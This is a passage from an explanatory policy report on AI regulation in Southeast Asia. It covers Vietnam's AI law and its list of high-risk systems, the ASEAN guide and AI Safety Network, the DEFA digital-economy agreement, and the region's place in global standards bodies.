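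The argument from fragmentation is better. If a lender offers the same app in five ASEAN countries and each government defines high-risk credit scoring differently, the lender needs five sets of tests and documents, and it may be tempted to launch first where the rules are weakest. The guide gives all five governments the same vocabulary, but it cannot require a regulator in one country to accept tests from another.

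LawTech.Asia, a legal website, argues that the ASEAN texts reflect the region's economic, social and cultural conditions, whereas the EU's AI Act comes from a fundamentally different context. Brunei offers some evidence that a voluntary text can change what governments do. It had no AI policy when ASEAN published the guide, but in 2025 it issued its own national guide, which cites ASEAN's as a key source. Brunei's guide is also voluntary, so this example shows only that one voluntary guide can lead to another.

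The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees value in giving companies room to experiment, but warns that ASEAN's approach "could slip into insignificance" without follow-through. It recommends national AI offices and a regional mechanism to review whether members apply the principles. Reviews would be easier to agree on than a treaty, and would at least provide evidence of whether anyone uses the guide.

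Some politicians hoped for more than a voluntary guide. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said Manila might seek an ASEAN legal framework when it chaired the bloc in 2026, according to DW's *AI regulations*. That year is nearly over, and there is no sign of such a framework. In June 2026 Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, was still calling on members to develop a common AI framework, according to Antara News' *Indonesia calls for joint ASEAN AI framework to bridge digital divide* (2026).

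### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam moved ahead of ASEAN by passing the region's first comprehensive AI law in December 2025. The law took effect on 1 March 2026 and sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems need technical documentation, risk management, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements. An outside body must do this check for some high-risk systems, and the provider may do it for the rest, according to China Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam*.

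The government's first decree with detailed guidance took effect on 1 May, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). A list of 46 high-risk systems, 31 of them in transport, followed on 15 August. The list covers six sectors but not policing.

Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems includes those used for credit scoring and automated lending decisions "without independent approval by credit officers" (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*, 2026). On the most natural reading, a bank can keep its system off the list if a loan officer independently approves each decision. In the EU, credit scoring is high-risk whether or not an officer makes the final decision. Vietnam's version rewards banks for keeping people involved, as the ASEAN guide recommends, but it also gives them a reason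 to hire officers who approve whatever the system decides. Its effect will depend largely on how regulators interpret "independent".

Kashyap (2026) reports in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, requested an 18-month moratorium two days before Vietnam's law took effect. Vietnam went ahead with the law, which already gave existing systems 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. For the systems on the August list, these periods end on 1 March and 1 September 2027. A bank that launches a fully automated lending system this month has to comply by 1 March.

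Vietnamese banks will therefore face high-risk duties three months before European banks. Vietnam is also stricter about older systems, which must comply by the deadline even if their design is unchanged.

Vietnam, a developing country with a one-party government, wrote binding AI rules and kept to its timetable despite industry pressure. This counts against the view that such rules are unsuitable for the region. Vietnam's law also supports the argument that ASEAN members should not copy the EU. According to Fulcrum, Vietnam borrowed the EU's risk-based approach but cut the number of tiers and drew on the more innovation-minded policies of Japan and South Korea. The deadlines for existing high-risk systems have not arrived, so it is too early to know whether the law will make any bank's decisions fairer.

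The law also leaves some questions open for borrowers who are refused loans. VietnamPlus reported on draft rules from Vietnam's central bank that would let customers complain about AI-based decisions and require banks to have a person review them. It is unclear whether the central bank has adopted the rules.

### Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore

Other members are moving more slowly. Malaysia's digital minister told Parliament in October 2026 that the government would introduce an AI Governance Bill early in 2027. Indonesia has drafted two presidential regulations, one on an AI roadmap and one on ethics. Fulcrum expected the president to sign them in early 2026, but according to Kashyap they were still unsigned in September.

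Thailand began drafting a law modelled on the EU's AI Act in 2023. Work then stalled for about two years, and the agency in charge later said the draft needed refining to suit local circumstances. The revised version would let each sector's regulator decide which uses are high-risk, on the theory that a banking regulator understands lending better than a general AI office. Indonesia plans something similar. The timetable for the Thai law was still unclear in February 2026.

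If these plans go ahead, the lender that offers the same app in several countries will be subject to a national list in Vietnam and to separate decisions by financial regulators in Thailand and Indonesia. The ASEAN guide does not prevent this, and a binding regional law that satisfied all eleven governments might be too weak to replace national laws.

Singapore has no general AI law, but its banks have good reason to take voluntary guidance seriously. In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses them, reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published good practices for the industry. Kashyap explains that the authority cannot fine a bank for ignoring these practices, but its inspectors can check whether the bank follows them and examine it more closely if it does not. A Singaporean bank would therefore have to explain its 600 wrongful refusals if an inspector asked. Indonesia's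 banking regulator has also issued AI guidance, and other ASEAN members with capable bank supervisors could do the same without waiting for an AI law.

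## Can Southeast Asian states shape global AI rules?

Vietnam has shown that a Southeast Asian state can write binding AI rules for its own territory. Influencing the rules that other countries follow is harder. A government can do it by joining the bodies where officials and engineers draft the rules, by offering a model that others copy, or by controlling access to a market so valuable that companies and foreign governments will negotiate the terms of entry. Singapore holds most of the region's seats in the drafting bodies. The ASEAN guide has had little visible effect outside the region, and the regional market is large but still divided among eleven sets of rules.

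### Who has a seat?

Technical standards set out how to build, test or document a system. Companies usually follow them voluntarily, but governments often rely on them in laws. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards were unfinished. A Malaysian company that wants to sell a credit model in Europe might therefore have to pass a bias test whose drafters never considered Malay names or income from street trading.

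The most productive standards group on AI is a joint committee of two international organisations, ISO and IEC. It developed or updated about 20 AI standards in 2022 and 2023. Its members are national standards bodies, which join either as participants, who vote on all official decisions, or as observers, who follow the work without a vote. *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues, 2024) counts 38 participants and 24 observers in April 2024. From Southeast Asia, it lists only the Philippines and Singapore as participants and Indonesia as an observer. None of the three led any of the working groups that draft standards, which are typically run by whoever proposed the standard.

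ASPI published this study, and the Australian foreign ministry paid for it. Bart Hogeveen and Baani Grewal, who worked at ASPI, wrote it with two co-authors from India's Centre for Internet and Society. Priyandita was not an author. The first four rows of the table use the study's findings, and the others are based on the membership of the summits and the network.

| Body or meeting | Who took part from Southeast Asia |
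|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI, April 2024 | The Philippines and Singapore as participants, Indonesia as an observer |
| AI focus groups of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), 2018 to 2023 | Singapore, with 5.8% of contributions to studies; no chairs or vice-chairs |
| Global Partnership on AI, 2023 | Singapore, including a leading role in working groups |
| UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, 2023 | Singapore; the 39 members came from 25 jurisdictions |
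| Bletchley Park AI safety summit, November 2023 | Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore signed the declaration |
| Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Singapore joined the leaders' declaration |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes, November 2024 | Singapore was a founding member |

Hogeveen and colleagues call most countries in the region "price-takers", meaning they accept rules written by technology leaders elsewhere. They blame a lack of political leadership in some countries, a lack of money and trained people in others, and the absence of large technology industries that could supply experts year after year. ASEAN also had no formal plan for engaging with global AI governance. Its working group on digital trade standards had a 2021–2025 programme that covered subjects such as electronic invoices and cybersecurity but not AI.

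These figures are more than two years old, and it is unclear how many ASEAN members have joined the ISO/IEC committee since. The UN advisory body finished its work in September 2024. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance that is open to every member state. All eleven ASEAN governments can therefore speak at the dialogue, but speaking as one of 193 governments gives a state less influence than a place on a drafting group.

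Even a strong position on a committee does not guarantee success. In 2019 Huawei, with support from two Chinese state-owned telecoms companies, asked the ITU, which then had a Chinese secretary general, to study a new internet protocol that would have given network operators more control over traffic. Hogeveen and colleagues explain that the proposal failed because the companies and engineers who would have used the protocol saw no need for it, and because standards bodies agreed that the subject belonged elsewhere. This is somewhat reassuring for small countries, but if the Philippines proposed a standard for testing speech recognition on mixed Tagalog and English, it too would have to persuade companies that they needed one.

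### Is ASEAN a "third way"?

People who call ASEAN's approach a "third way" mean that it offers developing countries an alternative to copying a great power. A government with few specialists can adopt voluntary guidance quickly, as Brunei did. Democracies, one-party states and an absolute monarchy have all agreed to the guide, so it might suit other regional bodies whose members disagree about politics. The Lowy Institute reports that the Gulf Cooperation Council and the African Union are watching ASEAN's approach closely. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that blocs like ASEAN are moving fast enough to establish lasting rules while rivalry between superpowers delays global ones.

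It is too early to say that the ASEAN guide shapes global AI rules. The guide is voluntary, and there is no public count of the organisations that follow it. It is also unclear whether any government outside Southeast Asia has adopted part of it. Interest from the Gulf or Africa could lead to imitation, but so far the guide has mostly borrowed from others. It draws on UNESCO, the EU and Singapore, and while other countries can still copy it, they might prefer to use those sources directly.

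ASEAN's members are also diverging. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from ERIA, a Jakarta research institute that advises the bloc, found that only six members had explicit AI strategies and warned of fragmentation. The Lowy Institute sees three possible outcomes: the voluntary principles could mature into common norms, members could align with the EU, the United States or China, or they could mix ASEAN's framework with outside ideas. Vietnam and Thailand best fit the third outcome, since both started from the EU's approach and changed it. Outside pressure has therefore not simply divided the region into blocs, but the two countries made different changes, which leaves other countries less of a common model to follow.

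Singapore's practical tools have a better claim to be a model for other governments. Hogeveen and colleagues recommend AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit for testing AI systems, as an example of how Indo-Pacific governments can combine and adapt methods from elsewhere. Companies across the region build applications on SEA-LION, a Singaporean language model that users had downloaded more than 200,000 times by June 2026 (Baharudin 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Using the model doesn't bind anyone to Singapore's rules, but a company that already uses a Singaporean test has a reason to ask other governments to accept the results.

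### The AI safety network

ASEAN's leaders took a step towards common testing on 26 October 2025, when they adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network. The declaration commits ASEAN to realising AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia led the project. After the bloc's digital ministers endorsed the idea in January 2025, Malaysia's digital ministry ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem*.

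The network is meant to pool expertise, guide policy, promote good practice and work with universities, companies and civil society. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, it mainly supports ASEAN's senior digital officials and the working group on AI governance. It is therefore part of ASEAN's civilian work, separate from that of the defence ministers. The network was not yet operating when the leaders announced it, and it is unclear whether it has started since.

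If it does start, it could produce evidence that people elsewhere lack. For example, its researchers might find that a popular chatbot refuses to write a scam message in English but writes the same message in Khmer or Burmese. The developer would then have a reason to fix the fault for everyone, and safety institutes in other countries could add the test to their own. This kind of influence doesn't require the authority to fine anyone, but it does require staff, computing power and access to the models.

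### What ASEAN signed in November 2026

Ministers from all eleven members signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Metro Manila on 14 November 2026, ending a process that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it is the bloc's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It covers digital trade, data flows between countries, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and it will replace a 2019 agreement on e-commerce.

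A binding treaty can still contain weak promises. If members commit only to cooperate on AI ethics, a government can keep that promise by attending meetings. In *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, predicted that the AI provisions would set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice without binding obligations, because most members had no AI regulations of their own. That prediction dates from November 2025, a year before the signing, so the final wording may differ. In *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), the Taiwanese news outlet 索引新聞 found no published text as of 15 November, and it is unclear whether ASEAN has released one since.

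A provision on source code could matter more for AI than the provisions that mention AI. JETRO expected DEFA to protect companies from having to disclose their code, with exceptions for national security. Under such a rule, if a central bank suspected a foreign company's credit model of penalising applicants from certain districts, the company might be able to refuse to hand over the code. The central bank could still test the model with made-up applications that differ only in the home district, which would reveal most kinds of bias, but it would have more trouble finding out why the model behaved that way.

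The agreement is not yet in force. Singapore's trade ministry says it will enter into force 180 days after the signing, which would be 13 May 2027. The ASEAN Secretariat expects early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). Before the signing, JETRO expected members to ratify the agreement first and thought this could take until late 2027 or 2028. *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism*, which Vietnam's chamber of commerce (VCCI) republished, also describes ratification as a separate step. It is unclear what will happen in May to a member that has not finished its domestic approval.

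Members will then have to change their own rules and systems, and they can do so at different speeds. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told reporters that countries that are ready can go ahead with particular projects and let others join later. The early projects he mentioned, none of which deals with AI, were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

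DEFA might make it easier for the lender that offers the same app in five ASEAN countries to combine customer data and train one model. This is uncertain because JETRO expected DEFA's data rules to resemble those in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an earlier Asian trade pact that lets each government decide for itself which restrictions are necessary. Under such rules, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam could keep their requirements to store some data locally. The lender would still face different AI rules in each country.

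### How much is the market worth?

Southeast Asia has about 680 million people, more than the EU. Forecasts of its digital economy vary widely. A 2023 study commissioned by ASEAN's members put it at almost US$1 trillion by 2030 on existing trends, according to *What is Asean's Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?* (Yeo, 2026). *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) reports that policymakers hope DEFA will help double that to as much as US$2 trillion. But Cepeda cites a newer estimate by Google, Temasek and Bain, who put the digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and expect it to pass US$1 trillion only by 2035. To reach US$2 trillion by 2030, it would have to grow by about 53 per cent a year. The two studies may not count the same things, but the US$2 trillion figure is a poor guide to the region's bargaining power.

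Market size also helps only if one authority can set conditions for the whole market. The EU can require a company to comply with the AI Act or lose access to 27 countries, whereas a company that dislikes Vietnam's rules can leave Vietnam and keep selling in Thailand and Malaysia. DEFA narrows some differences between members, but nothing known about it suggests a common AI regulator or a common condition for selling AI.

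Foreign governments want good terms in the region. In the chairman's statement on its October 2025 summit with the United States, ASEAN (2025) welcomed a programme of digital cooperation that included cloud computing, undersea cables and American support for the DEFA talks. An upgraded trade agreement with China, which also covers the digital economy, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Both are signs that the great powers value the market, but they don't show that ASEAN has changed how an American or Chinese company builds its models.

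### Singapore's year as chair

Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027 and has chosen "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as its theme, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in Jakarta in June 2026 that as chair Singapore wants to help small businesses use AI, invest in language models and governance toolkits for the region, make it easier to move data, and align members' approaches to governing AI.

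Indonesia called for a common AI framework the same month. Indonesia, the region's largest country, and Singapore, its most advanced AI power, therefore both want more consistent rules, though neither has committed to a binding text. They could start modestly by using the flexible method in DEFA. Singapore, Indonesia and any other willing members could agree to accept one another's tests of a credit model. If the arrangement worked, they could present it to the ISO/IEC committee.

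### Dependence on American and Chinese technology

The main obstacle is that Southeast Asia buys most of its advanced AI from the countries whose rules it hopes to influence. Its data centres depend on American chip designs, and its companies rent computing power and models from American and Chinese suppliers. Washington can restrict the chips through export controls. China is strong in other parts of the digital economy. Pitlo (2026), in *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation*, a column for China's state news agency, mentions submarine cables, stakes in regional e-wallets, Alibaba's control of the shopping platform Lazada and two data centres that Alibaba Cloud opened in Malaysia in June. Pitlo presents all this as partnership, but a government might also worry about losing it if it quarrelled with Beijing.

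Teo replies that countries should not define "AI sovereignty" too narrowly. Few could own everything from chips to applications, so Teo recommends that they focus on governing AI well, keeping a choice of partners and building up their own industries. This is sensible advice for a small state, but a choice of suppliers gives less protection when the technology is scarce. A company in Kuala Lumpur can switch cloud providers, but the old and new providers may both need the same restricted chips.

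Local models only partly solve the problem. Recent versions of SEA-LION build on models that Google, Meta and Alibaba have released for anyone to download. If those companies stopped publishing new ones, Singapore could keep running and adapting the versions it already has, but it would fall behind as the technology improved.

Host countries have some leverage because every data centre needs land, electricity and permits, and Teo expects the region's data centre capacity to triple between 2025 and 2030. Malaysia could, for example, require operators to report who rents large amounts of computing power. If it acted alone, the next investor might build across the strait in Indonesia, so a regional agreement would give each member more power than it has by itself.

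Dependence also does less to limit Southeast Asian states' influence over rules on the use of AI than over rules on how companies build the most advanced systems. A banking regulator in Manila can forbid a bank from using a model without human review, even if it does not own the model, because it supervises the bank. It would struggle to make a developer in California change its training data or delay a release.

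### Does conduct at home matter abroad?

If Priyandita's argument about military and police AI also holds for global AI rules in general, a government's credibility abroad depends partly on its conduct at home. Applying the argument this broadly is an inference from the 2024 article.

The inference is weak for technical standards, because engineers on an ISO/IEC committee can judge a proposed test for speech recognition without considering how the proposer's police behave. The United States and China also influence rules whether or not others admire their conduct, but their companies and markets give them leverage that most ASEAN members lack. A small state that wants others to copy its approach has to show that the approach works, and a voluntary guide that its own ministries ignore would be hard to recommend to the African Union.

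States' own conduct matters most on military AI, the subject Priyandita wrote about. If ASEAN called as a bloc for human control over the use of force, critics could point to the conduct of Myanmar's army. Individual members can avoid that problem by speaking for themselves. Singapore co-hosted the 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, and it could strengthen its case by publishing which decisions its own armed forces will never leave to a machine.
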